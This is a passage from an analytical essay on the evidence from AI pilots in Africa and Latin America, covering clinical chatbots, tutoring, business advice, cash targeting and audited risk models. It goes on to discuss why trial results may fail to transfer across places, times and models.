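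Every patient in the Kano study saw a doctor, even at the community clinic, where health workers usually provide the care, and many had extra tests. The AI never influenced anyone's treatment, so these benefits came from the study's design and from Gates Foundation and World Bank funding. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large Nigerian trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved both care and patients' health. A ministry choosing between software and staff should compare the chatbot with adding a doctor, although a doctor costs far more than the chatbot's four cents a visit.

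### Rwanda goes ahead

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to a programme that aims to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes it as a pilot whose success will be measured by what improves care for patients and health workers. The announcement specifies no outcome, comparison group or condition for stopping. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described only plans and funding.

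The closest evidence from Rwanda comes from a study of how well AI models answer clinical questions. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. AI models generally gave better answers than local clinicians did, at a far lower cost, though they did slightly worse in the local language. These results are a good reason to run a trial, but they show little about what will happen when a busy health worker enters only some of the relevant facts, the problem Abaluck and colleagues found in Kano.

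Agweyu and colleagues submitted their article in December 2025, five weeks before the announcement, and their trial had found no significant benefit to patients. A funder could still reasonably go ahead, since the tool is cheap, appears fairly safe and may help a little. But a programme of 1,000 clinics could also enrol the 139,000 patients Mateen thinks are needed to establish whether the tool helps patients. Rwanda could settle that question if the clinics start in random order and collect the same outcomes from the first day. Starting every clinic as soon as it is ready would leave no reliable way to tell what the $50 million achieved.

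The Gates Foundation has a fairly good record here, because it paid for the two trials with the least favorable results. It has also joined two other foundations in a $60 million fund for evaluating AI in health, according to The Borgen Project. Much more money is going to deployment. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion on AI tools over two years. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

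### An English tutor in Benin City

Pupils' gains are easier to measure than patients', because everyone in a class can sit the same test. In 2024 World Bank researchers tried a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then used GPT-4, and teachers guided the sessions. Martín De Simone and colleagues report the results in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025).

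The researchers chose participants at random from interested pupils. Participants scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the pupils who were not chosen, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Gains were largest for girls and for pupils who had started with higher marks, but pupils at every level benefited.

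The World Bank team compares the overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That sounds implausible for six weeks, but it reflects slow progress in the schools as well as the chatbot's effect, since the comparison implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The overall result also includes questions about AI, which the comparison group had not been taught, so the English result is the fairer measure.

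The larger problem is that the comparison group had no after-school programme. Participants got a computer, a teacher's attention and extra hours of English as well as a chatbot. A ministry can conclude that the whole package worked. Researchers would need a third group to find out what the AI added, with the same teachers and hours but ordinary exercises instead of the chatbot. The result does not apply to El Salvador's Grok programme unless its schools also provide the supervised time.

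### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

In 2023 Nicholas Otis and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Harvard Business School, ran an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners. A random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp anything about their business, and the others received an ordinary training guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no significant average effect on revenue and profit.

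The average combined a gain of just over 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand with a loss of about 8% for those who had been struggling. If the two groups are the same size, the average is a gain of (15 − 8) / 2 = 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal ups and downs of small firms. Subgroup results are less certain than results for the whole sample, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

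Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference came from which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. Someone who already knows how to run a business is better at telling good advice from bad. The health workers in Kano also had difficulty telling them apart, which is a serious problem for the common assumption that people will take the good advice and ignore the rest.

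An 8% loss matters to a family that lives on the takings of a small shop. No adverse-event system would detect it, and the owner might never suspect that the adviser was the cause. A sponsor that reported only the average could truthfully say that its product had done no harm overall, so a trial plan should require separate results for the participants who start out worst off.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the model Penda used, are both well behind current models. Newer systems should give fewer bad answers and may ask about a missing symptom or check whether an owner can afford a suggestion. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a snapshot of one model. Better models will probably help less when the problem was the user's choice or a fact that nobody entered, and only new trials can show how much they help.

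### Cash in Togo

Togo's use of AI led to a more tangible benefit. In 2020 the government set up Novissi, a pandemic relief programme that sent cash to people's phones. The government had no register of poor households, so when the charity GiveDirectly paid to extend the programme to rural areas, Emily Aiken and colleagues used AI to help decide who should get the money.

They used satellite images and other data to find the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed phone users about their living standards and trained a model to recognise poverty from patterns in phone records, such as how often people called. Registered applicants in those districts qualified if the model estimated that they lived on less than $1.25 a day. Those who qualified received roughly $15 a month for five months.

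Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the phone method used in Togo wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It wrongly excluded 9–35% more than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register and people were hungry. The method could not reach anyone without a phone, and it required phone companies to share their customers' records.

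In a later randomised study of the payments, the same team found that recipients had better food security and mental health. The cash produced these gains, and the AI helped by directing more of it to poor people. The researchers could not detect the improvement with a model that used phone records alone. A government that used phone data to evaluate the programme, as well as to choose recipients, might therefore have cancelled it even though it was working.

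### Two systems under audit

Novissi's model was meant to identify poor people, while the Latin American child-risk system was meant to identify children in danger. The auditors concluded that the child-risk system mostly identified poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that children received higher risk scores when their parents had less education and when average municipal income was lower. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk score.

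Leaving sensitive facts out of the model did not prevent unequal treatment. Indigenous children still received higher risk scores even though the developers had excluded indigenous status. The model also used 40 variables about mothers but only 15 about fathers. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to be rated high-risk, probably because many migrants have no national identity number and so barely appear in the records.

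Only about one in 23 children flagged by the model would be separated from their families, the outcome it predicted. About three children in 1,000 were separated, or 300 in 100,000. At the alert threshold, the model flagged roughly the 5% of children with the highest predicted risk. In a group of 100,000, that is 5,000 children, including 219 (73%) of the 300 who would be separated.

Whether a false alert harms a family depends on what the local office does next. A family may be glad of a visit from a social worker who brings food vouchers and a nursery place, but an investigation gives it a new problem because it is poor. The published findings do not establish which happened, or whether any child was safer as a result. Before auditing the model, Eticas had warned publicly that it would act as a poverty detector, so its auditors had a view to confirm, but the link between scores and income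 is a measured result. A government that wants to help poor families could select them by income instead, which is easier to explain and to appeal against.

Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, is a more favourable case. It checks vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, and by 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit from Eticas and published it in full. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital. In those records, the system predicted that 31% of men and 26% of women would die, but 17% of men and 12% of women did.

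Some over-prediction is deliberate, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm that a nurse can dismiss. Robot Laura worked less well for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its warnings about men were correct, compared with 39% of its warnings about women. It was also more likely to miss young women who later died. The auditors recommended warning staff about this and recalibrating the system. They did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive in hospitals that used it, so its main promised benefit remains untested.

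### Gains and costs compared

| Trial or system | Who ran or paid for it | Clearest gain | Harm or cost | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult rollout, Nairobi | Penda; OpenAI paid | Fewer errors in notes | Longer visits; alerts not reliably visible at first | Still in use in 2026 |
| AI Consult randomised trial | PATH; Gates Foundation paid | Better notes, slightly cheaper antibiotics; no proven health gain | 4% of reviewed red alerts at least somewhat unsafe | Still in use in 2026 |
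| AI feedback, Kano | Gates Foundation and World Bank paid | A doctor's examination and extra tests | Poor advice often accepted, but never used on patients | AI never guided care |
| English tutoring, Benin City | World Bank researchers | Better English | Stronger pupils gained more | Sessions ended after six weeks |
| Business adviser, Kenya | University researchers | About 15% for stronger businesses | About 8% loss for weaker ones | Continued access not in the abstract |
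| Novissi, Togo | Government and GiveDirectly | Cash, better food security | Some poor people missed | Payments ended after five months |
| Robot Laura, Brazil | Development bank paid for the audit | Early warnings; effect on survival unmeasured | Less accurate for younger women | Audit published |
| Child-risk scores, Latin America | National government | None measured | Poor families flagged | Audit never released |

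Most participants who clearly gained received something besides software, such as cash, a doctor's examination or supervised lessons. When the intervention was only AI advice, the benefit to the people it was meant to help was small on average, unproven or unevenly shared. This weakens the claim by some sponsors that access to a chatbot is fair compensation for taking part in a test.

The evidence still supports testing AI where people will use it. Without the trial in Kano, a ministry might have bought the software because reviewers liked the notes. The Kenyan experiment showed that struggling owners could lose money, which nobody would have known otherwise. These studies protected future users more than they benefited the participants, which is normal in research and acceptable if the risk is low and participants agree to it.

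The clinical trials also weaken the argument that useful tests require light rules. In Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues did not need a special zone or immunity from lawsuits to run their trial. They obtained ethics approval, written consent, permission from two county governments and a national research licence, and an independent board could recommend stopping the trial. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, which left a legal gap, and the researchers supplied most of the missing controls themselves.

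The Nairobi rollout gave OpenAI a favourable study of its product in a market it wants to enter, which critics can cite as evidence of extraction. In return, Penda received computing credits and technical advice, and its patients received care that may have been slightly better. This doesn't look like serious exploitation, since Penda wanted the tool, designed it and can replace OpenAI's model with another company's. The critics' account fits the child-risk system better on consent and accountability, although the families' own government sponsored that system.

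The record is weakest on the terms that apply after a trial ends. Post-trial access is a duty in medical research, but neither of the main Penda articles describes a guarantee that patients or clinics will keep the tool, although Penda has continued to use it. The abstracts of the tutoring and business studies, which are all that many officials will read, don't mention continued access or who owns the chat records.

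The Penda articles are clearer about data. Korom and colleagues planned to destroy the study data five years after publication. Agweyu and colleagues promise to put records without names in a public repository within a year, and until then PATH and a Kenyan ethics committee decide who may use them. But the articles' data management sections do not address whether OpenAI may train models on the notes that pass through its system. Before joining Horizon 1000, a clinic in Rwanda could ask for written answers about this and about what it will pay for the tool after 2028.

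## Whether results from one place hold in another

A health minister in Rwanda who reads the results from Nairobi's clinics has two things to check. The first is internal validity, meaning whether the researchers got the right answer for the clinics they studied. Random assignment and keeping track of nearly all the patients both help with that. The second is external validity, meaning whether the answer also holds elsewhere. Transferability is the degree to which it does. Even if the Nairobi trial was flawless, its results might not hold in Rwanda, because clinics there may have different staff, medicines and managers.

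The ethical case for a pilot also weakens if its lessons apply nowhere else, because participants bear a risk partly so that other people can learn something.

### Adjusting a result for another place

Researchers can correct for a difference between two places if they have measured it. They divide the trial into groups, calculate the effect in each, and weight each effect by how common that group is in the target, the place where someone wants to use the result:

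Effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

Suppose an AI system alerts clinic staff to likely mistakes. The alerts cut the share of visits with an error by 12 percentage points in supervised clinics, where a senior clinician makes sure that staff deal with them, but by only 2 points in unsupervised clinics. Most clinics in the trial have a supervisor, but most in the target country do not.

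| | Supervised | Unsupervised | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 12 + 0.20 × 2 = 10.0 points |
| Target country | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 points |

A ministry that relied on the trial's average would expect the alert to prevent errors in 10,000 of every 100,000 visits, but it would prevent them in only 4,500. By the same arithmetic, that figure would rise to 7,000 if the ministry hired enough senior clinicians to supervise half its clinics.

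### What the adjustment assumes

The calculation is right only if the alert does as much for a supervised clinic in the target country as it did for one in the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this assumption with a trial in Los Angeles. Researchers want to use its results in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results by age.

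The two computer scientists then suppose that the researchers recorded language skill, which is correlated with age, but not age itself. If language scores differ between the cities because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. But if people in both cities are the same age and New Yorkers learned the language younger, the result already applies to New York, and reweighting it by language score would make it wrong. Both explanations can fit the same scores, so researchers need to know why the cities differ as well as how much.

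A ministry could misjudge supervision in a similar way. In the trial, a supervisor might go through the alerts with staff every morning, while elsewhere "supervised" might mean someone signs a form once a month. The daily reviews produced the 12-point cut, so a clinic with only the monthly form should not expect the same cut.

The shares also have to describe clinics after they start using the alert. If managers trust the software and stop checking on their staff, supervision in the target country might drop from 25% to 10%, and errors would fall by only 3 points. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether researchers can transfer a result at all, but they must first specify how the two places differ.

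Researchers often can't tell whether a trial's results will hold elsewhere, because they never measured the difference that matters. An alert that recommends oxygen doesn't help patients in a clinic that has none. If every clinic in the trial had oxygen, the researchers had no reason to record it, and their data would not show that the benefit depended on it. The benefit may also depend on steady electricity, a hospital close enough for referrals, or wages that arrive on time. Random assignment guards against unmeasured differences between the groups within a trial, but not between the trial and other places.

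### How often results carry over

Development economists have run enough trials to test whether results from one place hold in another. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) used data from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme, including deworming, school meals and microfinance, and found that effects varied a great deal between studies of the same kind of programme. If someone uses one of these studies to predict whether a similar programme elsewhere will make things better or worse, the typical chance of being right is 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to *Generalisability*, an online guide to trial design.

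That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many programmes have effects close to zero, and mistaking a tiny gain for a tiny loss does little harm. It also varies widely between programmes. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Vivalt presented in 2019, the predicted direction was right at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, it was right only slightly more than half the time.

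A bed net keeps mosquitoes off a sleeping child in most places, but the effect of a loan depends on the borrower, the local market and how the borrower spends the money. An AI business adviser seems more like a loan, since it helped strong Kenyan firms and hurt weak ones.

The region a study came from explained little of the variation in results. In the online discussion *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, Vivalt comments that people pay too much attention to where a trial took place and that the details of how a programme is run matter. This complicates the case for testing AI where people will use it. A trial in the capital's best private clinics may be a worse guide for a rural clinic than a trial in a similar clinic across the border.

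Programmes had consistently smaller effects when governments ran them than when academics or charities did, even after Vivalt allowed for study size.

A Kenyan trial shows this difference unusually clearly because researchers tested the same idea under both kinds of management. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that children learned more when schools got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. As the Kenyan government prepared to hire such teachers nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues planned a trial in all eight provinces (*Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions*, 2012). An international charity would run the scheme in some schools and the Ministry of Education in others.

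The scheme raised test scores in the schools where the charity ran it but had no effect in the ministry's schools. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to problems in carrying out the programme and to the political response to a national scheme. A small trial by a charity would have missed that response, since nobody needs to fight a reform that affects only a few dozen schools.

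In a pilot, AI companies often send engineers, coach the staff and fix faults quickly, then hand the system to a ministry that has no budget for any of this. A pilot would be more informative if the ministry ran the system in half the sites from the start. If the system worked only in the sites the company ran, the ministry would know that it needed to pay for the support as well as the software.

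### Why pilots start in favourable places

Site selection bias arises when the places chosen for a pilot differ from those where officials will apply the result. The best measurement of it comes from an American energy-saving programme in which the company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households.

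In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott reweighted those results to match the households in the next 101 trials on traits such as house size and electric heating. This predicted an average saving of roughly 1.67%, about a third higher than the actual 1.26%. A second method of adjustment did worse. Officials planning a national programme from these predictions would have overestimated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

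The early results were a poor guide to later ones, though nobody had rigged the trials. Electricity suppliers in environmentally minded areas were keener to join early, and their customers responded more. Suppliers also tended to begin with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save, which was a sensible place to start.

A company testing a medical chatbot has similar reasons to choose clinics with digital records, reliable internet and an enthusiastic director. Penda, which designed its own tool and coached its staff to use it, is far from a typical African clinic. Its results may still be accurate, but Rwanda should expect somewhat weaker results unless its clinics get similar support.

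The bias can be dangerous in medicine. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates could take part. The operation looked effective, and its use almost doubled. Other researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been safer for some patients.

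These examples are not a reason to give up on trials. In the energy data, trials in other areas still predicted an area's savings better than non-randomized comparisons within that area. A mayor may learn more about cameras from a good trial in another city than from before-and-after crime figures in their own city. The bias is also not universal. Wang and Yang, who studied government trials in China, cite other economists who found little of it in trials of microcredit and conditional cash payments.

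### Trials of rules in China

China has tested rules on a larger scale than any zone developer could, in ordinary cities and counties as well as in special zones like Shenzhen. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses almost 20,000 government documents to trace 633 policy trials between 1980 and 2020. The central government wanted the trial sites to represent the country, but in 80.7% of the trials they were richer on average than the places left out.

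Local officials also tried harder during a trial, spending about 5% more in the policy area concerned, especially if they had good prospects of promotion. Taking part in a successful trial was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion, so the incentive was strong. When the government extended a policy to the whole country, officials elsewhere did not increase spending in the same way.

On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller after the national rollout than in the trial. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in the trial sites would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. This is a rough average over very different policies, many of which had aims other than growth. But the Wang and Yang (2025) version in the *Journal of Political Economy* confirms the main pattern, which is that trials tended to have favourable sites and extra effort.

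The central government did not fully correct for any of this. If a trial county's income from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, apparently because officials credited the policy for the increase.

A trial across more varied sites can show that a policy helps some places and hurts others. From the early 2000s, China let some counties deal directly with their province on money matters, bypassing the city government in between. The first counties were mostly well off, and richer counties gained from the change. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, which did worse under it. Wang and Yang estimate that in a national rollout, the gains and losses in growth would have cancelled out. The trial eventually reached 1,246 counties, and the government never extended the reform to the rest.

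These findings do not show that China would have done better without trials. About 46% of the policies never became national, so officials dropped many of them, and Wang and Yang explicitly leave the overall value of testing open. Local testing also has benefits that a comparison of sites can miss. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, report that about 80% of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 began with local governments. Industrial policies from the central government fitted local industry 18–22% less well, and some provinces with little wind got wind farms.

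The Chinese evidence is still a warning for small governments that promote their countries as places to test AI. When a president has called the country a testbed, officials have a strong reason to give the pilot the best schools, the fastest internet and the most attention. A foreign government that copies the policy will get the rules but not the extra effort that officials put into the pilot.

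### One zone is one observation

Wang and Yang could at least compare hundreds of trials. About a quarter of those trials had only one site each, so standard statistical tests do not work for them. A private zone such as Próspera is also a single site, so it has the same problem however many people sign up.

Suppose the share of new companies that default on their debts differs from zone to zone for ordinary reasons such as trade, crime and the weather, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One zone then allows AI agents to run companies while a similar zone does not, and the default rate turns out to be 10 points higher in the first. With *n* zones of each kind, the gap that arises from ordinary differences alone has a standard deviation of:

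√(5²/n + 5²/n)

With one zone of each kind, the standard deviation of the gap between them is about 7.1 points. Even if the rule had no effect, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would appear about 16% of the time. Registering more companies would not help, because every company in a zone shares the same police, port and courts. With 20 zones of each kind, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 points, and a 10-point gap would be convincing.

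In practice the problem is worse, because researchers cannot learn from a single zone how much zones normally vary. They can still learn something from a big, sudden change. If defaults tripled in the month a rule took effect and fell back as soon as the zone repealed it, few people would attribute the change to an unrelated cause such as the weather. Most effects of a legal system, however, are smaller and slower than that.

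The results are even harder to apply elsewhere when residents choose to join the zone. People who move to Próspera, or register a company there, probably like private arbitration and light regulation more than most Hondurans do. Reweighting cannot correct for this unless the zone also contains some people who dislike those things. Allcott calls this condition "external overlap", meaning that every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial. Residents who come to dislike the rules can also leave, so a survey after five years might find nearly everybody satisfied partly because the dissatisfied have left.

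A single zone of volunteers therefore gives almost no statistical information about how its rules would affect a whole country. Its residents' experience is better evidence of how those rules would work in another zone that attracts the same kind of people.

### Rules that nobody enforces

Weak regulation creates a further problem, because a rule's effect depends on whether anyone enforces it. Suppose a law requires companies run by AI agents to keep a record of every decision. Keeping the records costs $2,000 a year, and the fine for not keeping them is $10,000.

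| Chance of an inspection each year | Expected fine | Cheapest choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | Ignore the law |
| 50% | $5,000 | Keep the records |

A company that cares only about money will start to comply when the chance of an inspection passes 20%. A government that tests the law with a 1% chance of inspection will conclude that the law costs business nothing and does nothing for safety. Both conclusions would be wrong in a country with active inspectors. Reweighting the trial's results cannot correct them, because no company in the trial expected an inspection.

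Removing a rule that nobody enforced can be just as misleading. If hardly anyone in El Salvador would have sued an AI developer anyway, the country's liability shield may change very little, and its supporters could report that developers stayed as careful as before. In a country where people often sue, the same shield would remove a real reason to be careful. Foreign developers might also behave well in El Salvador because they face strict courts in their other markets, a pressure that a company operating only at home would not have.

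The objection has limits. A government with few inspectors may want to know how a rule works under that constraint, and it could learn this from a pilot in a similar country. Sponsors could also pay for independent inspectors during the test, but this would raise the same problem as the Kenyan teachers, because the inspectors might leave with the sponsor.

The argument for testing in a weakly regulated country is therefore weakest when the sponsor wants the results to inform rich countries. A company that wants to show Germany or California how a law on AI agents would work needs to test it where courts and inspectors would apply it.

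### What travels better

Some findings depend much less on where the study took place. If a speech system cannot recognize an accent in one clinic, it will probably fail with the same accent in another until the developer fixes the problem. Anyone who installs software like Penda's can also check, without knowing anything about Nairobi, that its alerts appear on the screen.

Findings about how a system can be misused also tend to hold elsewhere. The unexplained names in the Buenos Aires face-recognition system are reason enough for officials elsewhere to check who can add names to theirs. Findings about how often misuse happens are much less transferable, because the rate depends on who has access, what they stand to gain and who is watching them.

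Estimates of administrative work can be applied in other countries if the report gives them in hours rather than money. Suppose a regulator needs 60 hours of an engineer's time to check one AI system. The check costs $900 where engineers earn $15 an hour and $3,600 where they earn $60, but regulators in either country can use the 60-hour figure to plan.

Most of these findings could also be made where rules are strict. Engineers can discover a missing alert in a strictly regulated hospital, and a regulator in any country can count its own staff hours. Misuse is a partial exception, because some of it occurs only when officials think nobody is checking. Even then, researchers will not see it unless there is an independent record of searches.

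### How quickly AI results go out of date

Applying results to a later date raises the same difficulty as applying them to another place. A vaccine may stay the same for decades, so the results of an old trial can still apply to what a clinic buys today, but an AI company may replace its model several times before researchers finish one study. Suppose researchers choose a model and then spend six months on approvals, six on the trial and nine on analysis and publication. If the company releases a new model every six months, at least three newer ones will be available by the time the article is published.

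In the reweighting formula, the newest model counts as a group with no members in the trial. Researchers haven't measured its effect on patients, so they have to argue from what is likely to stay the same. Error rates and running costs can change suddenly. Medicine shortages and a clinic's lack of time to read advice usually last longer. Staff behaviour is somewhere in between, because people may check a model's answers less carefully once it seems more reliable.

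The ministry can compare old and new models at little expense by giving them the same recorded cases. If the old model gave dangerous advice in 40 cases out of 1,000 and the new one does so in 10, the new model is clearly better at answering those questions. But the ministry should not promise 75% less harm to patients, because staff who used to catch many of the old model's errors may no longer be looking for the new one's. For a system that thousands of clinics use, the ministry could run a permanent trial instead. Each time the model changed, a random half of the clinics would get the new version a few months before the rest.

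Developers can misuse the fact that trial results go out of date by dismissing any disappointing trial as a test of an old model and saying that the next one will do better. The next one may well do better, but favourable results go out of date too. A company that still advertises them should not dismiss unfavourable results of the same age because the software has changed.

A law's good safety record may go out of date faster than a bad one. Suppose a zone lets AI agents run companies and has no serious trouble for two years. The rules might be good, or the agents might not yet have been capable enough to do much business or damage. As agents improve, they will do things that the early test never included. The zone would need to review its rules with each major change in what agents can do, even if nothing had gone wrong.

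### Existence proofs and failures

Advocates of pilots can answer much of this by pointing out that one successful zone proves something is possible, even though nobody expects it to estimate an average effect. Shenzhen, for example, showed that a communist government could allow a market in land. A failure is useful too, because other countries can learn from it before they make the same mistake.

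A result from one place can show that something is possible, but this is useful only if someone doubted it. Próspera has shown that a registry can let an AI agent form a company. Few engineers would have doubted that, since the registry only has to accept an application from a program. People are less sure that such a company's suppliers would be paid, or that courts would know whom to hold responsible. Other governments would therefore learn more from a handful of these companies going bankrupt and settling their debts properly than from a thousand successful registrations.

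How much anyone should learn from a success or a failure depends on how likely it was anyway. Suppose a zone with good rules has a 30% chance of succeeding, because land, politics and luck matter so much, and a zone with bad rules has a 15% chance. Someone who starts out thinking that the rules are equally likely to be good or bad should then reason as follows:

- If the zone succeeds, the chance that its rules are good rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or about 67%.
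- If it fails, the chance falls to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.85), or about 45%.

A zone's success is some evidence that its rules are good, but a failure is almost no evidence that they are bad, because most zones fail whatever their rules are. Success is weaker evidence when the site was chosen because it was easy. If good rules succeed at such a site 60% of the time and bad rules 45%, a success raises the chance that the rules are good from 50% to only about 57%.

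If Próspera closed, its failure would reveal even less, because the dispute over its legal authority could sink good rules and bad ones alike.

The failure of one part of a project is much more informative than the failure of the whole. If an arbitration centre takes two years to settle a simple debt, or an insurer refuses to pay an injured patient, other governments can see what went wrong and ask whether it would happen to them. This is the best version of the advocates' argument, and it justifies careful case studies of single zones.

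Other governments can learn only from the failures they hear about. Wang and Yang found that China explicitly cancelled few of its failed trials, and that most just stopped spreading. A private developer has even less reason to publicise a failure, because it still has land to sell. If zone operators want credit for the information they produce, they should say beforehand what would count as failure, and publish every unpaid debt, injury and closed company along with the successes.
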